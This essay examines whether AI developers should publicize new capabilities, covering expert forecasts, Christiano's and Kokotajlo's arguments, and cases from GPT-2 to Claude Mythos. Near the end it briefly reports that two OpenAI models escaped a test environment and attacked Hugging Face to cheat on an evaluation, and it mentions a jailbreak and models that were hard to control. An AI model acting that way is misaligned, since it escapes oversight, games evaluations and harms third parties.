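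The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because both dates assume agreement before 2100, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 and an even chance by about 2057.

Strictly speaking, these are forecasts of what the panel will say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally treated answers about the panel's future opinion as direct estimates of how likely an event was. After criticism, the institute corrected the report and the post.

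The panel's big advantage over the AI Impacts surveys is that many of the same people answer repeatedly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Developers had released many new models in those nine months, so either the panel had already expected most of what the demonstrations showed, or it was slow to react.

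There is some evidence that the panel was slow to react to published results. It predicted the length of the software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the best model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, when the best result at the survey's opening was 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic had published other test scores for Mythos almost two weeks before the survey began, so many panelists must have heard of the model, but few seem to have realized how much it would raise this measure.

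Public demonstrations don't always bring forecasts forward. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks individual forecasters' published views on when AGI will arrive. The forecasters generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. Almost all of them moved their dates later in 2025, even though DeepSeek released R1 that January, and they generally moved them earlier again in the first months of 2026.

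### Who was surprised

People learn most from a demonstration when they had doubted the result, so past forecasts help estimate who would learn from one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

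Some of the errors were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach \$90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had produced a proof for one of these problems.

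But experts disagreed widely, so this surprised some more than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

If company leaders were the least surprised, rival developers probably learn less from each other's demonstrations than investors and officials do. This is consistent with the release of ChatGPT, when Google already had a similar chatbot. Demonstrations would then speed up a race mainly by influencing investors and officials, rather than by convincing engineers that something is possible.

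That inference needs caution because company leaders see their own unreleased models, so part of their forecasting success comes from private information. They also have a reason to sound optimistic whatever they believe. And a leader can be right about the general pace of AI but still be surprised by a particular rival, as probably happened with R1's reported cost.

Todd says he made his own mistakes because he didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. This explanation also makes individual demonstrations a less likely cause, because he and other forecasters could have made the same error if developers had publicized their results much less, as long as the underlying progress was the same.

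A developer could test the effect of publicity more directly by turning forecasts like OpenAI's into an experiment. Before each of a series of similar releases, it could ask forecasters how rivals would respond to a publicized launch and to a quiet one, publish the questions, and then toss a coin to decide which kind of launch to hold. After enough launches, it could compare the average difference in rivals' behavior with the difference forecasters predicted. At Anthropic's release rate in early 2026, 20 launches would take about a year and a half. Rivals would have to disclose when they changed their plans, and the developer would have to be willing to lose some sales on the quiet launches.

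## Whether the benefits of disclosure outweigh the acceleration

Nobody has run an experiment like that, so a developer deciding what to publish has to weigh a guess about the benefits against a guess about the harm. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is one of the few people who have put numbers on both.

### Christiano's case for sharing

In 2023, the evaluation group ARC Evals, now METR, was testing GPT-4 and Claude and had to decide how much to publish. At the group's request, Christiano, who had helped start it, explained in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* why he wanted it to share more. He was writing about test results, descriptions of models' strengths and weaknesses, and tips on designing agents, which are language models set up to carry out long tasks step by step. He didn't list methods for training new models.

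Christiano argued that developers are less likely to take adequate precautions against dangers they can't see. A company that underestimates its model may spend too little on protecting it from theft, or wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond largely to capabilities that look dangerous. The engineers who advance AI already know from daily use what models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else.

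He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. He also expected some acceleration, because people who learn that models are better than they thought may invest more. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times larger than the harms.

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10%, and better understanding lowers it to 8%. At Christiano's ratio, the acceleration adds back 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, so sharing still lowers the risk to 8.2–8.4%. But if he underestimated the harm tenfold, the acceleration adds 2 to 4 points, and the risk ends up at 10–12%.

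He expected only modest acceleration, for several reasons. The people most eager to build AI were already short of chips, money and trained staff, so getting a few more people excited wouldn't speed up progress much. He also complained that people blame acceleration on so many things, from media attention to popular products, that their estimates add up to far more than the total variation in the pace of progress.

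His argument applies better to test results than to product launches. Rivals can't distill a model from a published score. ARC Evals made its results even less useful to competitors by reporting how many agents completed each task, which makes the models harder to rank. A product launch is probably a more effective way to teach the public what AI can do, but it also attracts customers and investors.

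### Getting time back later

Christiano also argued that faster progress now can slow progress later, because of overhang. Suppose dangerous AI is 1,000 days away. A demonstration prompts developers to make an easy improvement to their agents, which saves a day. They would have found the same improvement later, once they were investing more. With that improvement already made, a later stage of progress takes half a day longer. Dangerous AI then arrives after 999.5 days, and the world has lost one day with weak AI but gained half a day with powerful AI.

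Christiano's best guess for agents was that half a day is regained later for each day lost now. He also guessed that a day with powerful AI is worth about two days now, because many more people will be working on safety by then and they will be able to study systems close to the dangerous ones. By these guesses, the half day regained makes up for the day lost.

The general formula is the number of days regained, times the value of a later day, minus one. Christiano was open to any figure from 0 to 0.9 for the days regained. This table shows the net result, in present-day days:

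| Days regained later | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If acceleration loses a day and none of that time is recovered later, the world is a full day worse off, however valuable later days are. If 0.9 days are recovered and later days are worth twice as much as the day lost, the world gains the equivalent of 0.8 days. Christiano's range therefore includes both a serious loss and a large gain.

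He thought acceleration in 2023 was harmful on balance, though less so than people feared, and that it might have been good earlier. He argued that if humanity had somehow trained GPT-4 for \$250 million in 2012, the risk would be lower today, because scaling up further would have been prohibitively expensive.

The half-day figure also applies only to agents, which had received little investment. Speeding up every part of AI by one day brings the end forward by exactly one day, so the later slowdown must average zero across all parts. If speeding up some areas slows later progress, speeding up others must make later progress faster. Christiano thought the figure for better and more plentiful chips was well below zero. If it were −0.5, and a later day were worth two days now, each day of acceleration would lose the equivalent of two days now.

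Much of the money that demonstrations attract goes into computing. A developer that buys existing chips gets a quick boost, but must then wait for manufacturers to make more. Money spent on new chip factories adds capacity for years. Christiano's optimistic arithmetic therefore applies better to a brief rush for chips than to a long construction boom.

### Why critics expect more harm

Critics answer that early speed-ups compound. If a discovery attracts an extra \$2 billion of investment today and investment grows 20% a year, that extra amount will grow to about \$12.4 billion in ten years.

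The speed-up doesn't get longer as investment compounds. Suppose total investment is \$100 billion and grows 20% a year. An extra \$2 billion raises it to a level it would otherwise have reached about 40 days later. After ten years, the extra \$2 billion has grown to \$12.4 billion, but that is still only about 40 days' growth. The same holds whenever the pace of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is, because jumping ahead by one day then brings every later milestone forward by one day. This kind of compounding counts against Christiano's argument because none of the lost time is regained later, but the amount of time lost doesn't grow.

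A demonstration does more damage if it permanently raises the pace of progress. If dangerous AI is 1,000 days away and new competitors make progress 1% faster from now on, dangerous AI arrives about ten days sooner. A demonstration could have this lasting effect if it persuades talented people to change careers, or leads someone to found a company that keeps competing for years.

Critics also reject the excuse that somebody else would soon have shown the same thing, because every developer can say this truthfully while all of them together do harm. In the earlier example, Alder demonstrates a capability in January and Cedar plans to do so in April. If only Alder stays silent, Birch matches the capability one month later than it otherwise would. If only Cedar stays silent, Birch is not delayed, but if both stay silent, the delay is four months.

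By the same reasoning, the benefits of a demonstration are also smaller. If Cedar was going to demonstrate the capability in April anyway, Alder's demonstration informs the public only three months sooner.

Christiano and his critics disagreed about the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The critics said a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game built on GPT-3, knew the technique for years before it spread, and that the delay drastically slowed AI progress. Christiano wrote that people had found it independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that it spread slowly partly because it didn't work very well yet.

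Later events partly support both sides. Reasoning models, which also write out a chain of thought, were a major advance, so the idea was as important as the critics feared. But OpenAI released o1 more than two years after researchers had published widely on chain of thought, so publicity alone didn't produce reasoning models quickly.

People who advance AI gain money and prestige, so critics want much stronger evidence for any argument that advancing it is safe. They also point out that one group can go ahead without asking anyone else. Christiano agreed that small groups shouldn't defy a consensus about risk, but he believed most safety researchers supported sharing this kind of information. He also argued that silence isn't a safe default, because keeping the public ignorant of what AI can do could itself lead to a catastrophe.

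### Research that stays private by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on preventing disasters from smarter-than-human AI, announced in its *2018 Update* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results inside the organization unless they decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

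MIRI couldn't tell in advance whether its theories would help people build more powerful AI. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make computers any faster. Others might resemble probability theory, which was central to inventing software that recognizes images, though it can't do so by itself. It can take years to find out which kind a theory is. Until then, a group can keep its work secret without losing the option to publish, but it can't undo publication.

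MIRI's policy was also supposed to help its researchers think. Staff had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit staff, raise money and get useful criticism from outsiders.

The research MIRI was most excited about didn't succeed. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the new directions it had started in 2017, and the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* says MIRI's leaders concluded that the effort had "largely failed". Secrecy may have contributed by cutting off outside criticism, but the problems were hard, and MIRI might have failed even if it had published its work. MIRI was also keeping theories secret, not test scores, so its experience is only indirect evidence about demonstrations.

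In 2023 MIRI turned to policy and public communication. Policymakers had become more willing to discuss the risk of extinction, and MIRI said the release of ChatGPT seemed to be one of the causes. At a US Senate forum that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

MIRI had worried about spreading AI ideas, but it was now building its strategy partly on public concern that ChatGPT had helped create. It didn't conclude that releasing ChatGPT was a good idea, and the same generation of models made some of its staff more pessimistic about how much more progress it would take to build a world-destroying AI.

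### The argument against building advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI. In the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he estimated that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected them to wait longer once they had AGI, which he defined as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thought their leaders would fear a public backlash, a government shutdown and competitors racing harder to catch up.

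In that case, only a few dozen people would be checking whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI that is misaligned but that this group believes is aligned. Even if the AI were aligned, the group could use it to seize power. He estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the company's safety arguments and studying its models.

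Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones on the way to AGI would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless". He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying, as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while Congress was still uninformed. If he is right, secrecy would mainly hide AGI from the American public. He still wants companies to keep the model weights secure, but also wants the public to know what the best systems can do and outside scientists to be able to study them.

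The largest technology companies kept increasing their capital spending rapidly through 2026, which casts doubt on the idea that rivals had no room to speed up in April 2025, when Kokotajlo made his argument. Even if he is right that announcements no longer speed up progress, they could still lead competitors to cut safety tests.

In the online discussion of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader objected that American companies probably don't spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Disclosures could show those companies promising research directions and help them secure very large investments. If outsiders got access to the models, rivals could also distill them.

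Another commenter replied that people in the industry and their investors basically know what is happening already, while the public can dismiss rumors as hype. On this view, a credible disclosure changes public opinion more than it changes competitors' behavior. The commenter thought the main question was whether companies spend less on safety when their rivals are closer behind.

One reader suggested, without much confidence, that disclosure might even reduce investment, because a company has less reason to pay for discoveries that its competitors will soon learn about. The same reader worried that transparency could put careful companies at a disadvantage if the most reckless ones learn from them. A rule that applied to every company would reduce this problem, but a voluntary promise might make it worse.

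Another commenter doubted that keeping a lead secret would hide much, because everyone in the field could already list the next problems to solve, such as longer tasks, better memory and fewer made-up facts. If so, keeping quiet would do little to slow competitors, since an announcement wouldn't teach them much.

### Whether early investment slowed later progress

Christiano expected heavy investment in 2023 to make later progress slower than it would otherwise have been. Developers bought far more AI chips that year, but progress later sped up. On Epoch AI's general capability index, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best score was still 126.5 in February 2024. From September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The best score had reached 162.5 by June 2026.

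Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. Those three draw mainly on mathematics and programming, which are easier to train models on because software can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

The timing is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speedup on its index to April 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, and a similar speedup in METR's measure of task length to October 2024.

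The acceleration doesn't refute Christiano, because his claim was about what would have happened otherwise. If developers had invested less in 2023, the jump might have come later and been steeper. The acceleration might also come from using up an overhang. In an online comment, Popst suggests that it may be temporary, because developers are scaling up new methods from very low starting points. For example, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 cost so little that DeepSeek could have increased it roughly twentyfold before it cost as much as the computing for the underlying model. Developers can't keep growing one part of training that quickly once it takes up much of their budget.

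However, there was no clear sign of a slowdown by late 2026. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. If AI is now speeding up AI research, time lost to acceleration may be harder to recover later. But each later day would also be more valuable, because AI could do more of the safety work. Christiano thought these two effects cancel out.

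Other technologies offer little evidence of overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where progress stopped because of an outside event and then caught up quickly. The closest example was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose rapidly for two years, though they didn't quite return to the earlier trend.

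AI Impacts suggests that catch-up is rare because bans tend to last, investors and talented people leave, and less money goes into the inputs. Keeping one result quiet doesn't have these effects, so unused improvements could pile up more easily than under a ban. But in preliminary work in 2023, the same group suggested that large advances in a technology don't usually slow the progress that follows, which would put the time regained close to zero.

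Progress could also slow for financial reasons. Li (2026) notes that many earlier technologies as far-reaching as AI is expected to be, including railroads, led to significant overinvestment. If AI investors overbuild and then pull back, the boom that demonstrations helped start will have sped up progress partly at the expense of later years, although developers would still have the data centers.

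In 2023 Christiano thought agents were unusually safe because they worked in steps that people could follow, and he guessed that training a whole agent by trial and error would add little. That guess was too optimistic, since Epoch links the acceleration partly to heavier use of such training. This weakens his safety argument for welcoming better agents, but not his case for publishing test results.

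### Whether policy followed visible capability

Christiano's prediction about policy has held up better. The US government asked for early access to new models after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. A developer can therefore prompt a government to act without a public release.

Governments don't always respond to a visible capability with caution. DeepSeek's R1 led mostly to talk of competition in Washington, and in September 2026 both the US and China rejected calls for a slowdown. Christiano counted policy responses as a benefit of sharing, but if a disclosure leads a government to race harder, its response is a harm.

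### What the disagreement comes down to

Part of the disagreement disappears once people specify what they want to publish. Christiano wanted to share test results. Kokotajlo wants to reveal capabilities and safety arguments but protect the weights. MIRI held back theories whose uses it couldn't predict. Someone could consistently support all three policies.

Christiano argues that disclosure mainly informs outsiders. These include voters and regulators, but also investors and rival governments, who can pay for a faster race. His ratio of 5 to 10 depends on the public and regulators using the information to reduce risk more than investors and governments use it to speed up.

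People also disagree about the value of extra time late in AI development. Christiano expects safety researchers to do some of their best work when they can study very powerful systems. MIRI doubts that technical research can succeed in time, so it would value an extra month mainly as a chance for governments to agree on a halt. If the next big advance could itself be catastrophic, there may be no later period in which to make up lost time.

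Finally, they disagree about what to do while these questions remain open. Someone who thinks developers should show that publishing is safe before they publish won't accept an estimate that ranges from losing a day to gaining 0.8 days. Christiano would decide based on the best available estimate, because he thinks silence can be dangerous too.

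## How developers have held models and results back

When developers have held work back, they have usually announced the new capability but withheld the model, part of the method or a few dangerous uses, rather than keeping the capability completely secret. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but declined to release in full.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, though users often needed a few tries to get good ones. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or automate spam. It published a technical paper, writing samples and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. The reason it gave was concern about misuse, and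 it didn't mention a race.

In May 2019, OpenAI adopted a staged release of GPT-2, publishing successively larger versions with time between them to watch for harm. The largest public version had 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. OpenAI released the full model, with 1,558 million parameters, in November.

Other developers had caught up by August 2019. That month, in a six-month follow-up, OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. None of these groups had published a model as large as the full GPT-2, but two master's students at Brown University did so later that month, over two months before OpenAI released its own.

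It is hard to tell how many of these groups the announcement inspired. GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of OpenAI's previous model, so other developers might have tried the same thing anyway. They also had OpenAI's paper and the smaller model to work from, so they had much more to learn from than proof that such a model was possible.

The decision to withhold the full-size GPT-2 provoked the Brown students. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, report that the students wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily replicate the model, which would make partial publication futile. Withholding the weights may also have spread the skill of training such models, because anyone who wanted the full-size model that summer had to train one.

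But some developers that copied OpenAI's model also followed its example in limiting release. The software company Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI initially withheld the large versions of Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that others could learn to detect it.

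Researchers used the delay in GPT-2's full release to study its dangers. In one test at Cornell University, 72% of people in one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. The extra months did not produce a reliable defense. Software could identify GPT-2's text with an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a working detector would need 99.9% or more.

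OpenAI borrowed the idea of "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program tell its maker before the public. This works for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. No similar patch can stop a reader from believing a fake article, and Shevlane and Dafoe think this difficulty is common in AI. They also suggest that researchers who expect someone else to publish the same result should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

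### Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held it back without announcing it. The company published some research on its language models but didn't launch a chatbot. OpenAI then released ChatGPT. In March 2023 Anthropic said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude can't have slowed the race much. If Anthropic had launched Claude at the start of August 2022 and set off the same excitement that ChatGPT did, the boom would have begun about four months earlier. Anthropic was little known, so its launch might have attracted less attention. Once ChatGPT had started the boom, holding Claude back could do little more to slow it.

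CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, examined the delay in its October 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The report treats it as a costly signal, meaning a statement or action that will cost the sender something if the sender doesn't follow through. Anyone can promise to be careful, so rivals and governments have more reason to believe a company that has something to lose. The report distinguishes four kinds of cost:

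- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- **Installment costs:** accepting a price that comes due later, such as continuing inspections.
- **Reducible costs:** paying at the start but possibly earning the money back, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

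"Decoding Intentions" classed Claude's delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up possible future revenue. It argued that the delay showed Anthropic wanted to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have caused at other companies. It judged OpenAI's detailed safety report on GPT-4 a less successful signal of commitment to safety, because ChatGPT had overshadowed it. Helen Toner, one of the paper's three authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and The New York Times later reported that Sam Altman had complained to her about the comparison.

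Claude's delay could do little to reassure rivals because hardly anyone knew about it. Anthropic explained its decision publicly only when the delay was ending, and by then a company whose chatbot simply hadn't been ready could have given the same explanation. A developer that wants to influence its rivals this way would have to announce its restraint in advance, which would also reveal that it has something worth holding back.

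### The dispute over Claude 3

On March 4, 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and said the largest version, Opus, outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks. This surprised some people who follow AI safety, because they thought Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had understood that this was company policy. The writer Gwern Branwen had a similar impression from a long conversation with Dario Amodei in October 2022. As Branwen remembered it, Anthropic planned to train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but to give outsiders access only to second-best ones. It would wait for another company to raise the standard, then catch up.

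Amodei also said in a 2023 interview that Anthropic had been relatively responsible because it hadn't caused the acceleration that began in late 2022. In another interview, he said the company shouldn't race ahead or stir up excitement about giant models, but needed models reasonably close to the best ones for its safety work. Anthropic seems to have told investors something different, since a leaked presentation for them predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

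Nobody in the dispute produced a written promise. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic committed only to being thoughtful about demonstrations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sets out which safeguards Anthropic must have before it trains or releases more dangerous models, but doesn't require the company to wait for competitors.

One Anthropic employee defended the company by saying that, before joining, he had understood its strategy as thinking carefully about when to release a model, rather than never advancing the state of the art. Other defenders argued that Claude 3 was hardly better than GPT-4, which was already a year old, and did worse on some tests than a later version of GPT-4. Branwen thought Anthropic may have told both groups the truth, since a company can be far ahead in its laboratory while selling a weaker model.

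Critics replied that people had given Anthropic money, or gone to work there, partly because they thought it wasn't racing, and that it was misleading for Anthropic to benefit from that impression without ever correcting it.

The evidence consists mainly of people's memories of private conversations, and Branwen wrote down his account only after Moskovitz's was known. But their accounts are much the same, so Amodei probably did describe an intention to hold back. The conversation with Branwen took place a month before ChatGPT's release, and Anthropic may have changed its plans when the race intensified. If so, the episode shows that an unwritten policy offers little reassurance, because outsiders can't tell when a company has dropped it.

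Claude 3 could have made the race worse by leading OpenAI to launch its next model early, though no one in the dispute had evidence that this happened. To launch three months early, OpenAI would most likely have cut testing or product development, since it still needed to train a better model than Claude 3. Google's Gemini Ultra had already shown that another company could match GPT-4, so OpenAI probably learned little from Claude 3 about what was possible.

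### Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic publicly described what Claude Mythos Preview could do but let very few people use it. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed this restriction to the "large increase in capabilities" and said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes a program that let selected organizations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software. The 11 launch partners besides Anthropic included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic committed up to \$100 million in free use of the model.

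This was a capability demonstration even though the public couldn't try Mythos. Rivals learned how well it did on standard tests, and software companies could confirm that the flaws it found were real. Anthropic wrote that the model's skill at hacking came directly from its general ability to understand and modify complex software. Rivals could infer that they needed only a model that was better at programming, not one specialized for hacking. The price, \$25 per million input tokens and \$125 per million output tokens, gave a rough idea of what such a model might cost to run. Google, which competes with Anthropic, was one of the launch partners and could use Mythos itself.

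OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber on April 14, a week after Anthropic's announcement. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model*, OpenAI fine-tuned a version of its latest flagship for defensive security work and would initially offer it to vetted organizations and researchers. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* calls the launch a direct response to Anthropic and contrasts OpenAI's plan to verify and admit thousands of defenders with Anthropic's much shorter list.

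OpenAI may have had much of this ready before Anthropic announced Mythos. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI had started its access program for security workers in February, two months earlier. OpenAI described the new model as preparation for its own more capable models. Mythos could still have affected the release date, but adapting an existing model doesn't advance the frontier much.

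On May 7 OpenAI began a limited preview of a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. A source told Axios that it was roughly on par with Mythos, although Mythos scored slightly higher on one major test (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). Anthropic had been the only company with this level of hacking ability for about a month. But OpenAI released the underlying model, GPT-5.5, in April, so it must have done most of the training before it could react to Mythos. The two companies probably reached similar capabilities independently.

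Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed. Nine weeks is a short head start, but it could be useful in this case, since Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison suggests that a head start does more good when defenders can write patches.

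A few days later the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Amazon had warned officials about a jailbreak, or way around the safeguards, that could expose Fable's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). On June 22, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to a level that rivaled Mythos. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the update drew far less publicity and political resistance.

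The difference in publicity is only one possible reason for the difference in treatment, so it doesn't establish that a developer can avoid alarming a government by staying quiet. OpenAI was offering its model to vetted defenders, while anyone could buy access to Fable 5. Officials had also had two months to get used to the idea of such models.

### Other reasons to keep Mythos back

One possible motive for holding a model back is publicity. Mint pointed out that Anthropic had built Mythos and run the tests itself, and that it stood to gain if people thought the model was brilliant. Mint still took the warning seriously, partly because so many software companies, including a competitor, had joined Glasswing. Gizmodo recalled that Amodei and two other founders of Anthropic had been at OpenAI when it called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary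 Marcus observed that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warnings, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and started selling the model.

Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve millions of users. Mint reported that Mythos would cost five times as much to use as its predecessor, Opus. That price is consistent with a very large model that is expensive to run. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* mentions a theory that new deals for computing power made the June release possible.

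Protection from copying is another possible motive. The Chinese developers that Anthropic had accused of distilling Claude would have found it much harder to distill a model that only about 50 known organizations could use.

The release date doesn't show which of these motives Anthropic had, because by June it had built safeguards against both hacking and distillation, and it may also have had more chips. It could have acted for all of these reasons.

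It's also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Logan Graham, who leads its team for testing dangerous capabilities, said the company had never formally planned to make Mythos Preview generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). If Anthropic wasn't going to sell the model anyway, its main decision was to publicize it, which would have given rivals more information than saying nothing. But saying nothing might not have been possible, because news of the model had already leaked.

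### Limiting help with AI development

Anthropic put another restriction on Fable 5, this time explicitly to avoid acceleration. In a passage of the system card quoted by Willison, the company said it had made Claude less effective at helping people build frontier language models, for example by designing AI chips or large training systems. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

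At first, users couldn't see when the restriction applied, so a researcher might get worse help without knowing it. AI researchers complained, and Anthropic changed the system within days. Fortune (2026) reports that flagged requests would now go to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and that users would be able to see when this happened.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse, in which the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research but everyone else could. Howard thought this would by definition stop the frontier from advancing, but a rival could use the model to build a better one and take the lead. The rule would still prevent a leader from using its own AI to keep extending its lead.

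Anthropic said in a risk report that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for writing code and generating data while the public couldn't use it. Limiting outsiders' use of a model for AI research could slow Anthropic's rivals without slowing Anthropic. This may be good if a wider lead makes a company more careful, but a company would also do this to protect its business.

### Results from models nobody else can use

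In October 2026 OpenAI released proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, produced with the help of an unreleased model. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that he used an unreleased version of Claude. He published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

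Such a proof shows other developers that current methods, or something close to them, are enough to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years. It doesn't show them how Anthropic trained the model. They also can't easily tell how much of the work Claude did, because Alpöge guided the approach himself until Claude overtook him near the end.

Publishing proofs also clearly benefits mathematicians, who can use them immediately. Publishing a list of unpatched security flaws would be far more dangerous. The main drawback of publishing a proof is the pressure it puts on rivals, and the few weeks since publication are too short a time to measure that.

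Publicity could be a motive here too. Alpöge released the proof the day after Anthropic's shares started trading, so the release can't have raised the price at which Anthropic first sold them. It could still attract customers and researchers.

Incidents sometimes reveal what a developer's unreleased models can do. OpenAI has acknowledged that two of its models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Axios linked unreleased models to that attack. Rivals and officials learned about this capability even though OpenAI hadn't chosen to demonstrate it.

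At the other extreme, a developer can disclose that a model exists and almost nothing else. In August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2", which did noticeably better than its other models on many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff were already using it heavily but that Anthropic had no plans to release it. Anthropic said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. A rival can learn from this roughly how fast Anthropic is moving, but not which capabilities it would have to match.

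### Whether to keep the strongest models internal

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions, described models that were far more capable than the public ones and that the companies had struggled to control in tests.

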